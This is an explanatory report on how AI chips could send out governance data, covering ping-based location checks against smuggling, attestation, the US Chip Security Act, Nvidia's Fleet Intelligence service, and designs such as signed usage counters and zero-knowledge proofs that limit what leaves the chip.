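# Limiting and securing the data that AI chips send out for governance

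## What leaves an AI chip and which secrets are at stake

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of those in large data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia, and a leading developer may use more than 100,000 of them at once. Several proposals for governing AI would use the chips themselves to help regulate how they are used. A chip might report roughly where it is or how much computing it has done, or stop working when a license runs out. Such functions are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms. They are built into an AI chip, its firmware or its server, and they help to check or enforce rules about the chip's use.

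A reporting mechanism has to send data out of a chip that also holds a company's AI model while the model runs. The owners of the model and of the data center therefore have reason to ask what data goes out, who receives it and what happens to it afterwards. The recipient might be the chip maker, an auditor, a government agency or the operator of a server that checks chip locations.

### Why governments want information from chips

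Export control is the more immediate motive. The US Department of Commerce began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules more than once since. The rules apply at the point of sale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that exporters and officials could not reliably tell who held a chip after export. Anyone willing to break the law could set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators could need years to expose it.

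In March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced an indictment over an alleged scheme of this kind, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. It involved about $2.5 billion of servers that a company in Southeast Asia had bought from a US manufacturer. The defendants allegedly sent large numbers of them on to China in unmarked boxes and set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors. Two alleged conspirators were said to have used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the fakes. A new indictment in December 2026 added a defendant and alleged that some buyers had ties to the Chinese military, as The Korea Times reported in *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The charges remain allegations.

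The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that AI chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000, and anything above that depends largely on a guess about how much smuggling never becomes public.

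Much of the appeal of checks built into the chip is that a key embedded in silicon is far harder to move than a sticker on a box. In November 2026 the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, whose toughest option is a location signal from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

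Governments also want to know about large training runs, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ operations until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Developers supply these figures themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical means of checking them. The problem is worse between rival states. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of where chips are, five include reports of computing use, and four rely on checks built into the chips.

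These two motives call for different data. For export control, a rough location may be enough, and nobody needs to learn what the chip is computing. A check on training requires information about the computation itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of detail: signed counts of operations, a judgment on whether the work is AI training, and proof of particular facts about the model or its training data.

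### One challenge and one signed reply

Suppose a US exporter has sold a chip to a company in Singapore, and the government wants evidence that it is still there. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable random number. The chip signs this number with a private key, a secret value stored inside it, and returns the result. The landmark's operator can then use the matching public key to check that this chip produced the signature.

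The landmark also times the exchange to limit how far away the chip can be, a method called ping-based location verification. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × *t* / 2 kilometers away. A reply that takes four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometers, too close to be in China. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. O'Gara and colleagues point out that to make a chip look closer, a cheater would have to extract its private key and use it in another machine near the landmark.

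The check is therefore only as good as the protection of that key. Nvidia publishes few details about how it protects the key on the H100, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked it out partly by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. The factory burns a unique key into fuses on the chip, where only a dedicated security processor can read it. The protected part that holds this key is called the chip's root of trust, because trust in everything else depends on it. When the chip starts up, it loads only firmware (the low-level software that runs its internal controllers) that has a valid signature from Nvidia.

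With attestation, the chip's signed reply covers its software as well as its identity. On the H100, the signed report holds 64 records with cryptographic fingerprints of components such as firmware and settings, and the verifier's software compares them with approved values that it fetches from Nvidia. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates involved is no longer valid. An ordinary attestation therefore sends some traffic to the chip maker even without a law that requires reporting. A valid attestation shows that approved firmware is running, but not that this firmware is harmless, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the relevant code.

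Cloud customers rely on attestation for confidential computing, in which their work runs in a hardware-isolated, encrypted area that the machine's operator cannot read. They check the attestation before handing over their model and data. Attestation for governance is harder to secure, because the party with a motive to cheat may own the chip and have years of unsupervised access to it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the physical protections in today's chips are inadequate against such an owner.

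### Four routes across the chip boundary

The chip boundary separates what stays inside the chip package, or a sealed module around it, from what people can read outside. Data crosses it in four main ways.

One way data leaves an AI chip is through its PCIe connection to the host processor, the ordinary CPU that feeds it work. Whoever operates the server controls the host, and in normal use an administrator there can read the GPU's memory and many of its control registers. Confidential computing blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues probed the main register space of an H100 and found that 7.94% of locations returned a value in normal use, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, in confidential mode. Nvidia has not publicly explained what all of those 1,042 do. In confidential mode, the data travel encrypted through shared memory, but most of the bookkeeping around each command stayed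 readable, and large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.

Chips that work together on one model exchange intermediate results over a separate, faster network, which Nvidia calls NVLink. The operator runs its switches. On the H100 this traffic is unencrypted, so anyone who can tap the connection can read it. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia fixed this in the next generation, Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes those chips running with encryption on both NVLink and PCIe. How much an eavesdropper inside the data center could learn therefore depends a good deal on how old the chips are.

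The management controller is a small, separate computer in the server that technicians use to maintain the machine. Its output is mostly telemetry, meaning routine measurements such as temperature, power draw, utilization and errors. Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support* lists functions for one of its servers, including sensor readings, a component inventory, health logs and GPU power limits. The operator usually reaches the controller over a separate network. On Nvidia's NVLink switches, for instance, the controller has its own port, according to Nvidia's manual. Controllers also receive data. Those in Lenovo's server racks can install new firmware, so giving an outsider access to read a controller's data may require safeguards that stop them from making changes.

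A chip also draws power, gives off heat and radiates electromagnetic signals in patterns that depend on its workload, and encryption doesn't hide these patterns. The operator meters the power, and outsiders can detect large data centers by satellite. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s. Ansari notes that power data alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

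Governance data is any data that crosses the chip boundary to monitor or enforce a rule. It is distinct from the traffic that users send for their own purposes, though both can travel over the same wire.

| Route | The user's own traffic | Possible governance data | Who controls the route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host link (PCIe) | Models, prompts, commands, results | Location replies, attestations, operation counts | Server operator |
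| Chip-to-chip network (NVLink) | Intermediate results, parts of the model | Which chips work together, and how many | Server operator |
| Management controller | Little or none | Telemetry, inventory, firmware versions | Server operator |
| Physical emissions | None on purpose | Power readings for a rack or building | Nobody fully; the operator meters power |

The last column leaves out the chip maker, which writes and signs the firmware and so decides what a chip can send. The operator decides what data leaves the building, and a customer who rents the chips has no control over either decision.

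AI chips already record much of the data that governance would need. Ansari reports that the H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and a user can reset such counters. A regulator would need versions that the user cannot alter. Users, meanwhile, worry that a message that looks permitted might carry extra information through a hidden channel, for instance inside a number that is supposed to be random. Even telemetry without a hidden channel may reveal more about the work than its sender intended.

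### Whose secrets, and who might take them

The developer of a model has the most to lose. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them gets the model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading developer does. Training data and training methods are valuable too. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, but a useful training trick may fit in a sentence, so a channel far too narrow to leak the weights could still leak the trick.

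A cloud company wants to keep secret who its customers are, how much capacity it has, and where its sites are. Its billing systems already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw, so a reporting duty might create little new information about customers but still share existing information with new parties. Chip makers keep their designs secret, which makes it harder for everyone else to trust the chips. O'Gara and colleagues argue that publishing how a mechanism works would help users trust it, but could also help competitors copy the chip and attackers get around its protections. They add that governments and armed forces also use AI chips, and that information about their capabilities is especially sensitive.

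A rival developer would probably want the methods most. O'Gara and colleagues fear that such leaks would speed up the race between developers, and that merely expecting leaks might do the same. Spy services already treat computing hardware as a major target, and an agency with data on everyone's chips would give them one place to attack. A dishonest employee of the recipient could take whatever the job gives access to. The smuggling case is relevant here, though only by analogy, because one of the accused was a co-founder and board member of the server manufacturer, and the US Department of Justice alleges that he and others deceived the company's own compliance team.

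The recipient may also misuse the data. A government could turn a safety measure into surveillance, and a chip maker could study customers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which now design their own chips. The usual precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for reading private communications. Objections to its privacy risks and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and influential proposal, holds that governing chips requires neither secret monitoring nor back doors. This describes what a careful design could achieve, and the proposal concedes that engineers would have to harden existing technology before anyone relied on it against a determined adversary.

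### The questions in dispute

The disagreement is about which data may leave the chip, what assurance users can have that nothing else leaves with it, and how secure the recipients must be. Some people want chips to regularly send a short, fixed list of data to an outside recipient because, they argue, a government cannot act on diversion it doesn't know about. Others would keep the measurements on the chip, check them there and send out only the result. A third group opposes any compulsory channel, arguing that anyone who managed to subvert a channel built for a trusted recipient could use it too.

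## The case for regular reports to an outside recipient

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that enforces export controls, has no direct way to tell where an exported chip is. It infers the location from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions and visits to overseas sites. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described this system in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). He said that a chip may change hands several times before it reaches the company that uses it, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

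Supporters of regular reporting want chips to answer a check at intervals, wherever they are. BIS would then have information to act on before a tip arrives, and a chip that stopped answering would give investigators a reason to look for it. Replica servers like those in the smuggling case of March 2026 could not pass such a check, because a replica has no secret key to sign a reply.

These supporters come from both US parties. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the main bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, in the House with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads it in the Senate (FDD Action, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, campaigns for the bill. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, by Dorsey (2026) of the conservative Heritage Foundation, presents it as a practical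 remedy for a situation in which "we have no idea where [the chips] go".

Supporters respond to worries about secrets by saying that a location report can be very small, with contents everyone knows in advance. It needs nothing from the user's work and gives the recipient no control over the chip. An inspector who walks through a data center sees far more of it than such a report reveals to a distant server. Supporters also expect exporters to benefit. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported that, according to the bill's text, better detection of smuggling is expected to allow more flexible export controls, with simpler and larger shipments to partner countries.

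### From a random number to a distance

In ping-based location verification, a landmark sends a chip a random number and times the chip's signed reply. The number travels over the internet and the data center's network to a server's host processor, which passes it to the chip, and the signed reply returns the same way. Without a valid signature, the timing doesn't show where the chip is, because any nearby computer could have answered.

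The number has to be unpredictable. If a smuggler could guess it, they could have the chip sign answers in advance and use an ordinary computer near the landmark to send them back at the right moment.

The time then gives an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

A signal in ordinary optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that takes 3 milliseconds puts the chip at most 200 × 3 / 2 = 300 kilometers away. The division by two accounts for the round trip. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 450 kilometers. A cautious operator would use the larger figure, because microwave links carry signals at close to the speed of light and a well-funded smuggler could set one up along part of the route.

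In practice the limit exceeds the true distance because cables take detours, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometers to the limit at fiber speed and 150 at light speed. If a chip model never signs in less than one millisecond, the operator can subtract that millisecond, which lowers the limits for a 3-millisecond reply to 200 and 300 kilometers. Congestion can only lengthen a reply, so repeating the check and keeping the fastest result can also lower the limit.

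A second landmark narrows the area further. If two landmarks are 500 kilometers apart and each receives a reply in 3 milliseconds, then at fiber speed the chip must be within 300 kilometers of both. That leaves a lens-shaped area 100 kilometers wide and about 330 long. With the cautious light-speed figure, the lens grows to 400 by about 750 kilometers, so the choice of speed matters a good deal near the border of a forbidden country.

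A landmark can often rule out China by a wide margin. Both mainland China and the island of Hainan lie more than 1,800 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a landmark there could rule them out with any reply that takes less than 12 milliseconds, even if signals travel at light speed. Hanoi is much harder because the Chinese border is less than 150 kilometers away. A landmark in the city would need a reply in under a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. A slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is in China. If a congested line in Kuala Lumpur stretched the reply time to 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometers away, a range that includes all of China.

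Satellite positioning signals are too weak to get through the walls of data centers and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CSET's researchers compared ping checks with several other methods, including GPS, video inspections and inventory software, on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only ping checks and physical inspections currently met all four criteria, and that every other method fell short on security.

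Supporters have several reasons to think existing chips can do this. Dorsey pointed to a demonstration of the timing method on Nvidia H100s. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, judged that Nvidia would need only a firmware update that would take little work to write. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to earlier research cited in the same article. Newsroom America reported Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could implement the bill's measures. But the US semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called such mandates potentially infeasible.

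A demonstration on cooperative machines leaves out the hardest problem, an owner who extracts the chip's private key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Under such a scheme, the chip might have to send the recipient evidence of those characteristics instead of a simple signature.

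### Every field in the exchange

The method needs only a few pieces of data, some of which do not come from the chip. The table lists what a single check would normally involve.

| Field | Where it comes from | What the recipient can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random number | Landmark | Nothing new, since the landmark chose it |
| Chip identity, as a serial number or certificate | Chip | Which chip answered, and often its model |
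| Signature on the random number | Chip's root of trust | That the chip's key took part in this exchange |
| Firmware fingerprints (optional) | Chip | Whether approved software is running |
| Network address | Data center's internet connection | Which network the reply came from |
| Date and round-trip time | Landmark's clock | When the chip was online, and its greatest possible distance |

The recipient also needs a record of where each chip should be and, usually, who owns it. This information need not pass through the chip, but storing it with the chip's replies makes those replies more sensitive. A single reply identifies one machine, while a year of replies from every machine, matched to a list of owners, shows how many chips each company has, roughly where they are, and when it added more.

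Nothing in the table describes the work on the chip. A ping check does not need the model, the prompts, the number of operations or the names of a cloud company's customers. Transformer reported that the timing method would not reveal exact locations or expose the data a chip processes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the method is not a back door, because a back door is hidden and undocumented access to a system. By that definition, a published protocol is not a back door. But outsiders cannot inspect most of the firmware behind the protocol today, so they cannot fully check that it does only what its maker has published.

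The small size of the replies offers some protection by itself. With common key sizes, the random number takes about 32 bytes and the signature about 100, so 200 bytes is a fair allowance for one exchange. A chip that answered every hour would send less than 2 megabytes a year. Even if a thief used every byte to carry stolen data, a single chip would need more than 280,000 years to send out a 500-gigabyte model.

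If 100,000 chips in a large data center each sent a different piece of the model, they could send all of it in just under three years with hourly checks, or about 68 years with daily checks. Supporters can make a good case that short replies at long intervals protect model weights, provided that someone sets the interval with this risk in mind. These limits would not protect a training trick that fits in a few sentences.

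### How much a rough location is worth

CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from Tech Times. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles (80 kilometers). The difference matters little for most countries, but achieving even 32-kilometer accuracy requires precise timing, because light travels that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds. If the network adds more unexplained delay than that, the location estimate will be less accurate.

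With a location accurate to within 20 miles, a recipient can usually tell Malaysia from China but cannot reliably tell one data center from another nearby. This imprecision helps keep a site's exact address secret, but it also makes it harder for an investigator to check whether a company has moved its servers across town to a buyer under different ownership.

The method also does not show who is using a chip, as Voltgrid News noted, drawing on the same CSET work. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will still answer every challenge correctly because it is where it should be.

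CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most careful assessment of these tradeoffs, and it is more reserved than the campaign for the bill. The researchers expect location checks to give investigators leads and to force smugglers to spend money on evading the checks. They call the cost feasible but "non-trivial". They also warn that the method has significant shortcomings, which they think have received too little attention.

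They simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare ping checks with physical inspections. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar, Feldgoise told Tavenner. This strongly supports pings as the cheaper tool, as long as the scenarios cover the conditions BIS would face. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up leads, because a landmark can detect that a chip has gone missing, but someone has to go and find out why.

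CSET's preferred design would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even after several changes of owner. CSET prefers this because a company that has sold its chips to a smuggler is unlikely to report them missing. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent operator with a BIS certificate run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. The design makes cheating harder but gathers more information in one place, so an intruder could obtain every company's records rather than just one company's.

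### What the Chip Security Act would require

In June 2026, Huizenga offered the fullest recent version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would require covered AI chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that lets someone reliably verify whether the chips have gone illegally to a destination of concern. Those destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that the Secretary of Commerce adds. The requirement would cover chips designed or marketed for data centers and the computers that contain them, but not ordinary central processors, network switches or any chips inside the United States.

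A ping check is one way to comply with the amendment, which also allows on-site audits, owner's declarations by reliable companies and any other method that satisfies the Secretary. The ping check must use a trusted landmark and secure software or firmware. Audits matter most for data centers with no internet connection, which could not respond to a landmark's ping. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund counts this flexibility in methods among the bill's strengths. The Secretary could require different methods for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of smuggling.

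The bill sets a short timetable. After it became law, the Secretary would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. This first rule could rely only on techniques already feasible at enactment. Further assessments would follow from the second year onward, and each could lead to stronger requirements within two years of its completion. If the bill became law with these terms in December 2026, the first rule would be due by December 2027 and the first stronger requirements could arrive as late as 2030.

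The duty would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already in foreign data centers would therefore seem to fall outside the main requirement as long as they stay there.

How the rule handles reports matters a great deal for protecting the user's secrets, and the amendment leaves this largely to the Secretary. The final rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after companies have had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering. Under such a rule, BIS would learn about these cases, while whoever ran the checks could keep the replies from chips that were where they should be.

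Elsewhere the amendment gives the Secretary much wider powers. The Secretary could verify the owner and location of any covered chip abroad and keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips could be required to supply the information. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. That description fits a rule that requires reports only of exceptions much better than it fits a government register of every exported AI chip, and the June text would permit both.

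Control over the chip is another disputed part of the bill. Nvidia has objected to kill switches, which would let an outsider shut a chip down, and the Action Fund replies that the Act explicitly forbids them. The wording is somewhat weaker than that. The Act may not be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or one that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. A regulator would find it hard to justify a kill-switch mandate under such a law. But the clause does not stop a chip maker from adding a kill switch, and another clause leaves the government's other enforcement powers unchanged.

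The limit on hardware changes is also narrow, because it covers only location mechanisms. The Act would not direct the Secretary to mandate one that requires physical changes to the chip. The ping method fits this limit because it needs only software or firmware. A later requirement for another security mechanism, such as better protection against tampering, could still involve new hardware. For such later requirements, the amendment directs the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

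These limits address a fear that earlier work had encouraged. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended timing-based checks as the most promising approach and said regulators might one day combine them with other mechanisms to lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. Supporters of the current bill have dropped that ambition, at least from the text. A chip that fails its check would keep running, and BIS would have to act through investigators, fines and export licenses.

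The bill has moved quickly in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*, which reproduces congressional records. In a statement from Huizenga's office, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, linked the bill to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which also calls for location verification. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled for the first time that he supported a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defense package, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

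Congressional negotiators released their compromise defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on December 8. It reportedly includes the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the South China Morning Post and others, the bill was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9. Both chambers would then hold final votes, which Bloomberg expected within days. As of December 9, the Chip Security Act was close to passage but not yet law. The negotiators may have changed its June wording, including the limits on kill switches and hardware.

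### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated the bill, Nvidia built its own reporting system. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for companies that run large numbers of its GPUs, and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs an agent, a small program with public source code, on each server. The agent collects data about the GPUs and sends it to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can see data on its whole fleet.

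Most of this data concerns the ordinary running of a data center, not export control. When Nvidia announced the service, it said customers could use it to track power use, utilization, memory bandwidth and the health of the connections between chips. They could also find overheating machines, compare software settings and spot errors before a part failed. Nvidia described the data as read-only, meaning the service could observe the GPUs but not change how they work.

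Location verification uses part of the same system. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. This evidence can be more convincing than a list of serial numbers, but its strength depends on the chip. Voltgrid News, again citing Tech Times, reported that Nvidia supports attestation for Fleet Intelligence only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The older H100 can sign attestations for confidential computing, so the restriction seems to come from this service rather than the chip's basic abilities. Without a signed statement, the recipient must rely more on data that the server's operator could alter.

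Nvidia has gradually made its Fleet Intelligence service less optional. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia first required cloud providers in the region to join a monitoring program to gain official partner status. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the US. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia described the software as a secure tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said it already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

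That number gives limited support to the claim that regular reports are practical. It is Nvidia's own figure, and a single leading AI developer may use as many chips. The installations so far also came largely from customers with a commercial reason to take part. A smuggler has a strong reason to interfere with the software, so experience with willing customers is a poor guide to how well it would resist tampering.

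Fleet Intelligence also sends a much wider range of data than the bill's supporters defend. The table compares it with a ping check that sends only the fields listed earlier.

| | Ping check alone | Fleet Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and approximate location | Yes | Yes |
| Power, temperature, utilization and errors | No | Yes |
| Signed by the chip | Always | Reportedly only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
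| Who collects the data | An independent operator, in CSET's proposal | Nvidia |
| Route to the US government | Up to the final rule | BIS audits, and possibly more |

A supporter of the bill could fairly answer that nothing in the June text requires the extra telemetry, and that operators who find it useful are free to send it. That is less reassuring for a company that now has to install the software to keep buying Nvidia's chips. Utilization and power readings reveal far more about the work on a chip than its location does, and the company that receives them also designs the chips. CSET recommended an independent operator to avoid this kind of conflict of interest.

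As Voltgrid News pointed out, Nvidia has not told customers when the requirement will start, which GPU generations it will cover or what will happen to providers that refuse. It also has not said whether BIS will receive Fleet Intelligence data outside audits, the omission that matters most for confidentiality. If BIS sees the data only when it audits a customer, that customer may know what the agency is looking at. A continuous feed would give BIS current data on every covered site, which an intruder at BIS could steal.

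### Chips used from abroad

Even the most precise location report cannot show who is using a rented chip. The Department of Commerce addressed that gap in November 2026 with new rules on remote access to GPU servers. The rules mainly concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia has announced that it will apply the rules worldwide, and it supports legislation to give them explicit legal authority.

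The rules require a different kind of evidence. A landmark can help check that a chip is in Singapore by timing its reply, but the name of the customer renting the chip is in the cloud company's contracts and billing records. A government that wants to check both the location and the customer needs the chip's small report and access to some of the company's most closely guarded commercial data.

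## The case for checking on the chip and sending out only the result

A ping check can send very little data because nobody needs to know what the chip is computing. Rules about AI training are harder to check because the evidence includes details of the training itself, such as how many operations went into a model, which data it learned from and which safety tests it passed. A developer who hands over that evidence also reveals much of what a rival would want to steal.

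Some researchers would therefore leave the evidence where it is. A protected program, or a small processor beside the AI chip, would measure the chip's work, check it against the rule and send out only the result. O'Gara and colleagues, whose paper came out of a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, want any mechanism to disclose only narrowly specified data, to as few people as possible. Ideally, the chip's owner would know about and agree to each disclosure. CNAS's proposal likewise relies on users making claims, such as how much computing a training run took, that another party can verify without seeing the underlying sensitive data.

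The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Its originator, Dalrymple, described it in *flexHEG* (2025) as a set of security requirements for hardware that protects confidential data without giving anyone a covert surveillance channel. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea for use between rival states. An ideal inspector would look at everything in a data center and tell the other side only whether the owner had kept the agreement. There is no inspector that all the major powers would trust with that much access, so the paper proposes building one from open-source hardware that every side can examine.

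The same principle can reduce the data in a location report. A FlexHEG chip could measure how long an exchange with a landmark takes, without identifying itself, and sign a statement that it is in a permitted area. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) applies the argument to models whose weights anyone can download, and prefers safeguards in the chips to restrictions on the models.

### A signed usage total

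In the simplest design, a meter on the chip counts something that tracks computing work, such as arithmetic operations or clock cycles, the root of trust signs the count, and the chip sends it out. O'Gara and colleagues want a counter that only goes up and keeps its value when the power fails. Flash memory wears out if the chip rewrites it constantly, so they suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value in a power cut.

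A report would contain the chip's identity, the time, the count and a signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, allow 16 bytes for an identity and 12 for a count. A timestamp and a common type of signature bring the total to about 100 bytes. The recipient learns how much work the chip did but not what the work was.

One chip's total is of little use for a rule about models, because a large training run uses many chips. Adding up the chips' totals as results pass back and forth can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a running total of 3,000. If A adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the result took only 3,000 operations.

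Petrie and Aarne solve this with a list that has a separate entry for each contributing chip. Each chip attaches its list to any data it sends to another chip, and the receiving chip keeps the higher count for each entry. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips already exchange.

The list of the chips' signed records stays among the protected chips during the run. If it went out with the finished model, a reader could see how many chips took part and how much work each one did. The chips can instead combine the records into a single total and report only that the model took fewer than a given number of operations. Reporting this upper bound instead of the total provides most of the confidentiality, because the exact total never has to leave the chips.

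### A verdict from a protected program

Confidential computing allows a more complicated check. The developer and the regulator agree on a checking program, and an attestation shows the regulator that the chip is running it. The developer then gives the program the training code, data or records to be checked, which stay hidden from the regulator and the machine's operator. The program runs the check and signs the result.

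The chip sends out only the verdict, a signature, a fingerprint of the model or run that the verdict covers, and an attestation that contains fingerprints of the software. Nobody can reconstruct a model from its fingerprint, but anyone who later obtains the same file can match it to the fingerprint.

This arrangement can also protect the regulator's secrets. A developer who knew the questions in a safety test could train a model to pass it, so the regulator may want to hide the questions while the developer hides the weights. According to Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, an earlier project built a prototype of such an evaluation with existing confidential computing.

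Testing whether a count exceeds a limit is easy. Testing whether an unknown workload is AI training is harder, because this must be inferred from patterns in power use, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the data came from a cooperative computing center, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, 1,000 workloads would produce about 50 wrong answers, and a developer wrongly accused might have to reveal its work to clear itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead produce a different, harmless workload that triggers the same mistake.

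Another proposed method relies less on guessing. The developer declares each calculation, and the checking processor recomputes a random sample to check the declarations. A Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, so a checker that can repeat one unit's work would need about half a percent of the chip's computing power. Alternatively, an AI model running locally on secure hardware could read the records and release only its judgment.

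### A zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics, whereas the protected program relies on the hardware.

A small example shows how this can work. A company wants to prove that it knows the secret number *x* behind a public value *y* = *gˣ*, in a number system where nobody can feasibly work back from *y* to *x*. It picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *gʳ*. The verifier replies with a random challenge *c*. The company returns *s* = *r* + *cx*, and the verifier checks that

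*gˢ* = *t* × *yᶜ*

A company that didn't know *x* could not reliably answer an unpredictable challenge. The verifier, who never sees *r*, cannot work out *x* from the answer.

To prove compliance, a developer would need to send only three things: a commitment, which is a fingerprint that ties the developer to one training record without revealing it; a statement about that record, such as "this record contains fewer than 10²⁶ operations"; and a proof that the statement is true.

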